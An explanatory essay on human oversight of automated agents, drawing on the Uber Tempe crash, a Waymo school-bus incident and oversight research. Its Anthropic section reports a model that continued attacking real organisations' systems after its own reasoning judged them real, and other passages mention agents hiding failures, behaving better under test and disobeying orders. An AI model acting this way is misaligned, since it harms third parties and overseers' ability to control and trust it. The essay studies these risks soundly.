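On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system was controlling the car, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and video. This timeline comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

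| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and never predicts that she will cross the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency but holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
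| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow the car gradually | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Turns the wheel |

The domain-model assumption failed. The designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the system changed the woman's label, it also discarded the record of where she had been, so it treated her as a new object and could not detect that she was moving across the road. The system made errors in perception as well as prediction, so correct probabilities for pedestrians would not have been enough while it was labelling her a vehicle or a bicycle.

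The company had good reason to expect pedestrians to cross mid-road. Its cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they met such pedestrians. Their training included motorised dummies that stepped out in front of the car. The operators therefore knew about a danger that the model left out, and this kind of independence should keep the number of unguarded situations low.

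The operator in the Tempe crash had completed three weeks of training and had driven the route 73 times with the system in control. The NTSB ruled out her experience and her knowledge of the system as factors. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She may well have had what the CAS papers call "a sufficient understanding of the agent's capabilities", but she didn't prevent the crash because she wasn't watching the road.

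The system's design also relied almost entirely on the operator. Uber programmed it to delay hard braking for one second because false alarms could cause dangerous manoeuvres, and it did not warn the operator during that second. Uber had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever the automated system was in control. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, this braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her path and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one.

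Investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding. They based this on sight lines, lighting and braking tests, but didn't measure how quickly people respond after watching an automated car for a while. The police officer who checked how far away a pedestrian was visible knew to expect one. The evidence also can't show how often operators had prevented similar collisions. Uber identified 18 operators who broke its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, but it seldom checked the videos unless someone had reported a possible violation, so the real number of operators who broke the policy is unknown.

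### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The car sent a question to a human assistant working remotely from Michigan: was this a school bus with active signals? The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

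The overseer assumption failed here because the person gave the wrong signal. In the shared-error calculation, an overseer can only fail to stop a mistake the machine has already made. In Austin, the car had stopped correctly and then drove on because of the assistant's answer. Oversight can therefore introduce errors as well as miss them, particularly when an agent asks for help because it is uncertain and then treats the answer as certain.

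The exchange resembles verified autonomy, except that the car asked about a fact instead of asking permission to go. To answer such a question, an assistant needs an accurate view of the scene more than knowledge of what the car can do. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Its preliminary report doesn't explain the assistant's mistake or describe what the assistant could see, so we can't tell whether better training would have helped. A poor or delayed image could have misled even an expert. Five other vehicles, driven by people, also passed the bus during the same stop.

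This was one of a series of incidents that may not all have the same cause. By January 2026, Waymo's cars had received at least two dozen violations involving Austin school buses, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. At least four came after a November software update meant to fix the problem. Waymo said that none of the events involved a collision and that it was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers.

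The company had already formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software, which suggests that the cars' own handling of school buses was also at fault. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026) to examine whether the recall worked (Chen, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, 2026). NHTSA has not yet reached a finding, and the preliminary report on the January incident can't show how many of the other incidents involved a remote assistant.

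### A false premise shared by testers and models

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its AI models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model has to break into a computer on a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were told that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, the models did have internet access, and neither company knew.

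This is close to the worst case of shared error. The models had a false description of their situation, and their overseers, who had written it into the instructions, believed it too. They didn't watch for attacks on real systems because they thought the models couldn't reach any. The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic found them only in July, when a similar disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to review 141,006 past test runs. The two affected organisations that it managed to contact hadn't noticed either.

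Three different models were involved, and they responded differently to signs that the systems were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** eventually described the target as real in its written reasoning, in all four of its runs, but carried on. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- **Claude Mythos 5** noted early on that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then concluded, wrongly, that it was still in a simulation, and never returned to the question.
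- **An internal research model** concluded late in its run that its target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. This view fits the research model, which stopped once it had a correct picture of its situation. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model continued the attack after its reasoning had at least partly corrected the false premise. A better domain model isn't enough for an agent like this, which also has to treat harm to real systems as a reason to stop, even when it is instructed to attack.

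Anthropic wrote this account itself and has an interest in how people understand the events. When it published the account, it was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic also warns that the comparison was not controlled, so the newest model may have behaved better because of its particular test. The six runs out of 141,006 don't give a useful rate of such behaviour, because Anthropic doesn't say how many runs had both a live connection and a real system that the model might mistake for its target. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public versions and says would have blocked the attacks.

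### How reliable agents weaken oversight

The operator in Tempe had supervised the same route dozens of times. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this kind of experience makes people worse at the job: "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more of the work, the person supervising it gets less practice and follows events less closely. The problems left to that person are the rare and difficult ones, so they have to step in when they are least prepared.

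An overseer also has fewer chances to learn where an agent fails when the agent is more reliable. If an agent fails once in 100 attempts, someone who watches 200 attempts has a 13% chance of seeing no failures. If it fails once in 1,000, the chance is 82%, so most people who watch 200 attempts would see no failures and might reasonably conclude that the agent never fails.

The evidence for declining attention is fairly strong. In its Tempe report, the NTSB reviewed research on what it calls automation complacency, including studies of air traffic control, aviation crashes and simulated industrial monitoring. People detect fewer failures when a system rarely fails, though the effect is smaller in simple tasks. In 2026, the NTSB found that overreliance on automation had contributed to two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's partial driving automation. In the earlier experiment with planted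 commands, testers also refused fewer dangerous commands after approving fifty or more prompts.

Crash investigations are a biased sample, however, because they cover journeys on which supervision failed and leave out those on which a driver took over in time. They can show that inattention contributed to a crash, but not how quickly attention declines or how many drivers become inattentive. The experiment with planted commands took place within single sessions, so a break might have restored the testers' attention.

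The evidence that overseers lose their skills is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues report no experiment of their own but cite research on people who use AI systems for long periods, including signs of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They call this initial evidence, and writing an essay is quite different from supervising an agent. Tempe doesn't support this part of the argument either, because investigators found no lack of experience or knowledge.

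People may also adapt. Mitchell and colleagues respond that earlier tools, such as search engines, gave people results to evaluate, whereas agents take actions that people have to authorise while a longer plan is under way. They also expect agents to change faster than people can adjust. But experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual steps and interrupt more often, which a simple decline in oversight does not easily explain. They may have learned where to look. Testing this would require knowing whether they interrupt at the right moments.

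The most speculative part of the argument concerns training. If developers treat approval as a sign of success, an agent trained on the approvals of tired people may learn to write confident, simplified plans that are easy to approve. Overseers would then read even less carefully. An agent that could predict what its overseer won't check could also conceal its failures there, so the overlap between its errors and the overseer's would not be accidental. Mitchell and colleagues describe this feedback loop as a potential one. They cite research in which agents concealed failures, but it doesn't show that approvals from tired overseers caused the behaviour.

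Even if oversight declines, the whole system may become safer because the agent fails less often. The following invented rates show how the two effects combine.

| | Agent fails | Overseer misses | Unguarded failures in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early agent | 1 in 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Improved agent | 1 in 1,000 | 60% | 6 |
| Improved agent in unfamiliar conditions | 1 in 100 | 60% | 60 |

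The improved agent fails a tenth as often, but the number of unguarded failures drops only from 10 to 6. It would be no higher than 10 even if the overseer missed every failure. The danger comes when conditions change, perhaps because of a new city or the agent's first winter, and the agent goes back to failing once in 100 attempts. Its overseer is then no longer attentive enough to make up for it. People may also give a trusted agent more work, or work with higher stakes, and it can then do more harm even though it fails less often.

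In a CAS, declining attention can also increase the agent's autonomy without any retraining. Suppose a car needs stopping in 20% of its attempts at one kind of junction. A driver who catches 90% of these cases overrides 18% of the attempts. This is above the navigation experiment's 15% limit for unsupervised autonomy, so the car stays under supervision. After 100 attempts, the driver's attention slips and they catch only 40% of the cases, so they now override 8% of attempts. If the car pools all its records, the share of overrides falls below 15% after another 43 attempts. Under the experiment's rule, the car then gets permission to make the turn alone, even though it still needs stopping in 20% of attempts.

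## Can a system rely less on its overseer?

The car in the last example pooled the overrides its driver made while attentive with those made after the driver's attention slipped. Mahmud and colleagues extended the CAS model so that an agent can record such overrides separately.

### Overseers who change

The original CAS model has one overseer, who behaves the same way throughout and can always rescue the agent. The extended model, a contextual competence-aware system, adds a state for each operator, such as available, busy or tired, and one for the wider context, such as the weather or how many other vehicles need help. The feedback profile λ, the cost of help and the human transition function τ_H all depend on these states, so a tired operator may fail at a task. The model also predicts how the states will change, so the agent can plan to reach a difficult place when the right person is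 free.

In a small example by Mahmud and colleagues, a robot can collect a reward of 100 by crossing ice or 10 by staying on normal ground. Experts can steer it safely over the ice, but apprentices would probably let it slide into the water. On each trip, the operator is equally likely to be an expert or an apprentice. The original CAS can't distinguish them, so it estimates that people succeed on ice about half the time and always takes the 10. The contextual system crosses the ice when an expert is there.

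In a larger simulation, a drone photographed four places with help from an operator who also assisted other drones. The operator could be available, partly available or busy. The table shows the average results. The total is roughly the task reward minus the penalty for human help.

| Planner | Task reward | Cost of human help | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person does everything | 263 | 241 | 22 |
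| Chooses who is in control, ignoring the cost of help | 286 | 178 | 107 |
| Original CAS | 260 | 144 | 116 |
| Chooses who is in control, counting the cost of help | 228 | 52 | 175 |
| Contextual CAS | 213 | 24 | 188 |

The contextual system did worse at the task than the original but asked for far less help. Whether that is an improvement depends on the value of the operator's time. If the penalty for help were less than about 40% of what the simulation assumed, and both systems kept to the same plans, the original would score higher overall.

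These planners knew their true competence in advance, so the table compares their plans, not their learning. In a separate run where the systems had to learn, the contextual one came to use the best level of autonomy in every case, while the original did so in only 78%. A simulated delivery vehicle gave similar results. The original also reached 100% when the weather and time of day stayed fixed, though more slowly, but fell as low as 70% when they varied.

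In return, the agent has to observe every operator's state. Mahmud and colleagues consider this reasonable for a fleet with remote operators. It probably is reasonable for detecting that an operator is busy, since the software that assigns the calls knows who is taking one. Tiredness is harder to observe, and no sensor detects that someone is mistaken about the agent. The agent also needs signals for every combination of situation and operator state. Ruling out an override probability of 0.05 took 59 attempts in the earlier calculation, so with three operator states it takes 177.

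The extension does not change the autonomy profile κ, so a permission that one operator grants still applies when another takes over. Mahmud and colleagues mention that κ could also depend on the operator but leave this to later work.

Separate records can make an inattentive overseer more dangerous. Suppose the car has a camera that detects when its driver is distracted. In the last example, the driver overrode 18% of attempts when attentive and 8% when not. If the car applied the 15% limit to each record, it would stay under supervision while the driver was watching and be allowed to act alone while the driver was distracted, although it needs stopping equally often in both cases. A correct domain model would prevent this, because the planner would account for the crashes that a distracted driver fails to stop. The contextual model therefore relies less on the overseer but at least as much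 on T.

### Inferring the overseer's condition

An agent that can't observe whether a person is tired may be able to infer it from how well they perform. *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models* (Costen, Rigter and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that chooses at each step whether a person or an automatic controller operates a machine. The system keeps a probability for each condition the person might be in and updates these probabilities after every result.

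In their drone example, a person takes a good photo 90% of the time when alert and 30% of the time when tired, and the automatic controller succeeds 60% of the time. Suppose the system thinks there is an 80% chance that the person is alert, and then the person takes a bad photo. An alert person would have done so with probability 0.1 and a tired one with probability 0.7, so the chance that the person is alert falls to

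(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.36.

The person's chance of taking a good photo next time is now about 52%, so the system switches to the automatic controller.

Costen and colleagues also gave the system a wrong estimate of how quickly people tire. The estimate gave a person an even chance of being tired after seven photos, while the true number ranged from 1 to 13. When the simulated person tired sooner than expected, a planner that treated people as tired after seven photos wasted much more fuel. The system that learned from results stayed closer to the best possible performance, because a few bad photos were enough to correct it.

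The system still has to know how an alert person and a tired person perform. Costen and colleagues assume that these profiles are accurate. For a second test, on the computer game Angry Birds, they built each profile from 150 recorded games, with software standing in for skilled and unskilled people. A person who fits none of the profiles would be assigned to whichever one their results most resembled. (Mahmud and colleagues based the two "chooses who is in control" planners in the table on this system, but let them observe the operator's state, so their comparison doesn't test its main advantage.)

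Inferring a person's state from results also works better when the person operates the machine than when they watch it. A bad photo wastes a little fuel and suggests that the operator may be tired, but a supervisor's lapse of attention may leave no trace until the machine makes a mistake that nobody stops.

When several robots share an operator, each can learn from the help that the others receive. In *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator* (Costen, Gautier and colleagues, 2024), robots bid for the attention of a person whose skills are unknown. Each bid reflects the robot's expected gain from help, plus a bonus if helping it would reveal more about the person. Without the bonus, the bids would undervalue information that is useful mainly to the other robots. In two test domains, the method did better than one that assumed the person's success rates were known.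 It still assumes that the robots' own behaviour is known, so it too depends on a correct domain model.

### Feedback about what comes next

Each signal so far has referred to what the agent is doing at that moment. Basich's dissertation, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy* (2023), calls this reactive feedback and proposes extending the learning model to proactive feedback, which people give because of what they expect the agent to do soon. *Learning Constraints on Autonomous Behavior from Proactive Feedback* (Basich, Mahmud and Zilberstein, 2023) is a conference paper on the same subject.

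The distinction matters most for careful overseers. Suppose a driver knows that the car can't turn left safely past a parked van, and takes the wheel 50 metres before the junction. The car is still driving straight ahead, so a CAS records an override of driving straight. It may learn to hand over control on an easy stretch of road and nothing about the left turn. An agent that allows for proactive feedback could connect the override with the turn.

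To interpret an override, the agent needs an estimate of what the driver expected the car to do. If the car had planned to go straight on at a junction and the driver overrode it because they wrongly expected it to turn left, the override gives the agent information about left turns but none about its actual plan.

### What the overseer thinks happened

An overseer can also be wrong about what the agent has already done. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from an experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched on video and sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball but looked as if it was holding it. Lang and Forré propose interpreting feedback as a judgement of what the evaluator believed the hand had done.

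They describe a belief as a list of features, each with a strength, and assume that the person's rating adds up the value of the features they believe are present:

rating = Σ (believed strength of the feature) × (value of the feature).

Suppose only two features matter: "the hand is near the ball", with value n, and "the hand grasps the ball", with value g. An evaluator sees the misleading video and gives it 10 points. A learner that uses what actually happened records only "near", infers that n = 10, and trains the hand to hover in front of the ball. A learner given the evaluator's beliefs records both features and infers that n + g = 10.

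This avoids the mistake but doesn't settle the values, since the evaluator might care only about grasping or only about being near. Suppose a second video, filmed from the side, shows the hand near the ball but clearly not holding it. If the evaluator gives it 0 points, then n = 0 and g = 10. If every camera angle made "near" look like "grasped", no amount of feedback would separate the two values. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if the combinations of features that people believe they see are varied enough to reconstruct, by adding and scaling, every combination that can really occur.

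The method assumes that someone understands the overseer, instead of assuming that the overseer understands the agent. In the basic theory, the learner knows exactly what the overseer believes about each observation and infers only the overseer's values. Lang and Forré accept that this is unrealistic. They show that a less exact model is enough if it can represent every set of values and ratings that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building such models from the internal features of large AI models. Their paper is theoretical, and they leave testing on real people to future work.

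The learner also needs accurate information about what happened, which is a problem in the fog example. The driver stays silent because they think the car can see in fog. To avoid counting that silence as approval, the system's designers would have to know both that the car can't see in fog and that the driver thinks it can. But designers who knew the car can't see in fog could put fog into the domain model and wouldn't need to interpret the silence at all. Modelling the overseer's beliefs is more useful when a reliable record of the outcome exists but the overseer didn't see the outcome, for example when a software agent changed a file that its user never opened.

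### Should an agent ever disobey?

An agent might instead accept that its overseer makes mistakes and treat each instruction as evidence of what the person wants. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that estimates the person's preferences from all the orders so far and then does what seems best. The person knows their own preferences but doesn't always give the best order. Better orders are more likely, as in the earlier formula for a person's choices, but β divides the value here, so a higher β means more random orders.

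They prove that a robot making the best use of this evidence never does worse on average than an obedient one. The two behave identically only if the person always gives the best order. If the person is less reliable, the robot eventually gains more from ignoring their mistakes but takes longer to learn what they want.

In a simplified example, a driver prefers either caution or speed, the car starts by assigning each a probability of 50%, and the driver's orders match the preference 80% of the time. The driver orders the car to wait nine times, then says "go". Each order to wait multiplies the odds that the driver prefers caution by four, and the order to go divides them by four, which leaves odds of 4⁸, or about 65,000 to 1. The car therefore keeps waiting, which is right if the driver misspoke.

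But perhaps the driver said "go" because an ambulance was coming up behind, and the car's model doesn't include ambulances. The car will treat a good order as a slip. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots that lacked some of the features people cared about obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that obeyed every order. If an order isn't the best choice under any preferences such a robot can represent, the robot will never follow it. Robots with extra features that people didn't care about obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the robot that always obeyed.

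Being wrong about β, which represents how reliable the person is, did less harm, at least for one kind of robot. A robot that picks the preferences under which the past orders are most probable takes the same actions whatever value of β it assumes. Its estimate depends only on the ratio of preferences to β, so a wrong β makes all the preferences look stronger or weaker without changing their order. The same guarantee doesn't hold for the theoretically optimal robot, which also uses prior beliefs about what people want.

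Milli and colleagues also propose a check for missing features. The robot obeys a set number of initial orders. For each one, it works out which preferences would best explain that order alone, and whether it would have chosen the ordered action if it had those preferences. A robot with the right features nearly always should have. If the robot would have chosen differently too often, it keeps obeying. With ten initial orders, this check improved the results of robots with missing features and did not worsen the other robots' results in the long run.

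The check can find only problems that show up in the initial orders. If an ambulance appears on one street in a thousand, there is a 1% chance that at least one of the first ten orders will involve one. This is a serious objection to discounting the overseer, who is there partly to deal with whatever the designers left out. An order that makes no sense to the agent may be the overseer's mistake, or it may be the only warning that something is missing from the model. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that until then it is "crucial" that they err on the side of obedience.

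The objection applies mainly to orders to stop. Doubting permission to go ahead can make a system safer, as the school bus incident in Austin suggests. Suppose the car had been 90% sure that it was looking at a school bus with active signals, and that remote assistants answer such questions correctly 95% of the time, independently of the car's own errors. After the assistant's "No", the probability of a school bus would still be 32%, which is far too high to drive past. A car that treated the answer as evidence would have stayed where it was and asked again. (These percentages are invented, since the preliminary report doesn't give the real ones.)

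One possible rule is to obey every order to stop but require more than a single "yes" before doing something dangerous. The rule needs exceptions, because stopping isn't always safe and some people who take the controls shouldn't have them. Milli and colleagues give the example of a child who accidentally switches a car to manual driving. A CAS already obeys orders to stop. An override takes effect immediately, however unreliable the driver, and noise in the driver's feedback affects only what the car learns from it. An agent can therefore obey feedback at the time and still give it less weight when learning.

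### Autonomy based on results

All these methods still learn from what people do or say. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) recommends using the agent's results as well. Its companion report on AI agents proposes that people approve actions at points chosen according to risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Developers should loosen these requirements once performance data show that an agent is reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default".

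This would help with the driver who never intervenes in fog, because a record of results would include the near misses. Fewer requests might also reduce approval fatigue.

Results collected under supervision can make an agent look better than it is. Suppose that 20 of a car's 1,000 attempts at a turn would end badly, and the driver stops 18 of them. If the company counts only completed turns, it sees 2 failures in 982, or 0.2%, when the rate without a driver would be 2%. Counting every override as a failure avoids this error but overstates the failure rate if a nervous driver stops turns that would have gone well. To correct for both problems, the company would have to work out, perhaps in a simulator, what would have happened if the driver had not intervened.

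Someone also has to recognise failures. A collision is obvious, but users of the web-browsing agent in the earlier experiments missed nearly half of its wrong results. If the performance data come from users accepting or rejecting the agent's work, their mistakes will distort the data that were meant to replace their judgement.

The tests must also resemble the situations the agent will meet. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Suppose a car passes that many tests, all in clear weather, but 2% of real trips are in fog, where it fails one time in five. Its real failure rate is one in 250, four times the limit. If the testers had picked 3,000 real trips at random, about 60 would have been in fog, and the car would have failed about 12 of them. A random sample of that size would probably still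 miss a problem that affects only one trip in 100,000.

Even a representative sample can go out of date, because an agent may take on different work as it gains autonomy, and the agent itself can change. Bengio and colleagues warn that an agent which keeps information between sessions may stop behaving as it did when it was approved, and they want monitoring that doesn't depend on the agent's own reports. Their research priorities for agents include closing the gap between tested and real-world reliability, and designing tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. A model that behaves better under test could be given more autonomy than its ordinary behaviour justifies.

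Autonomy therefore has to be revocable, which gated exploration doesn't provide for. How quickly it can be revoked depends on how much people still check. Suppose an agent now works without approval, a reviewer examines one action in 20, and a change in the agent's environment causes it to fail once in 50 actions. On average, the reviewer will first see a failure after 1,000 actions, by which time the agent will have failed about 20 times. The company can probably accept 20 badly formatted files, but it can't accept 20 payments to the wrong people.

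Bengio and colleagues describe proposals that would let an overseer prevent lasting harm even after an agent has acted. Google Cloud, for example, has called for "undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that people can reverse them together. The overseer would then only need to notice a bad action while it can still be undone, rather than stop it beforehand. This works for edits to a document, but not for a collision or a confidential email that the recipient has already read.

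For some actions like these, developers have removed the decision from both the agent and the user. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's web agent Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines certain high-risk tasks. These refusals work even if the user is careless or mistaken. But the developers have to know in advance which tasks are too dangerous, and the agent has to recognise them when they come up.
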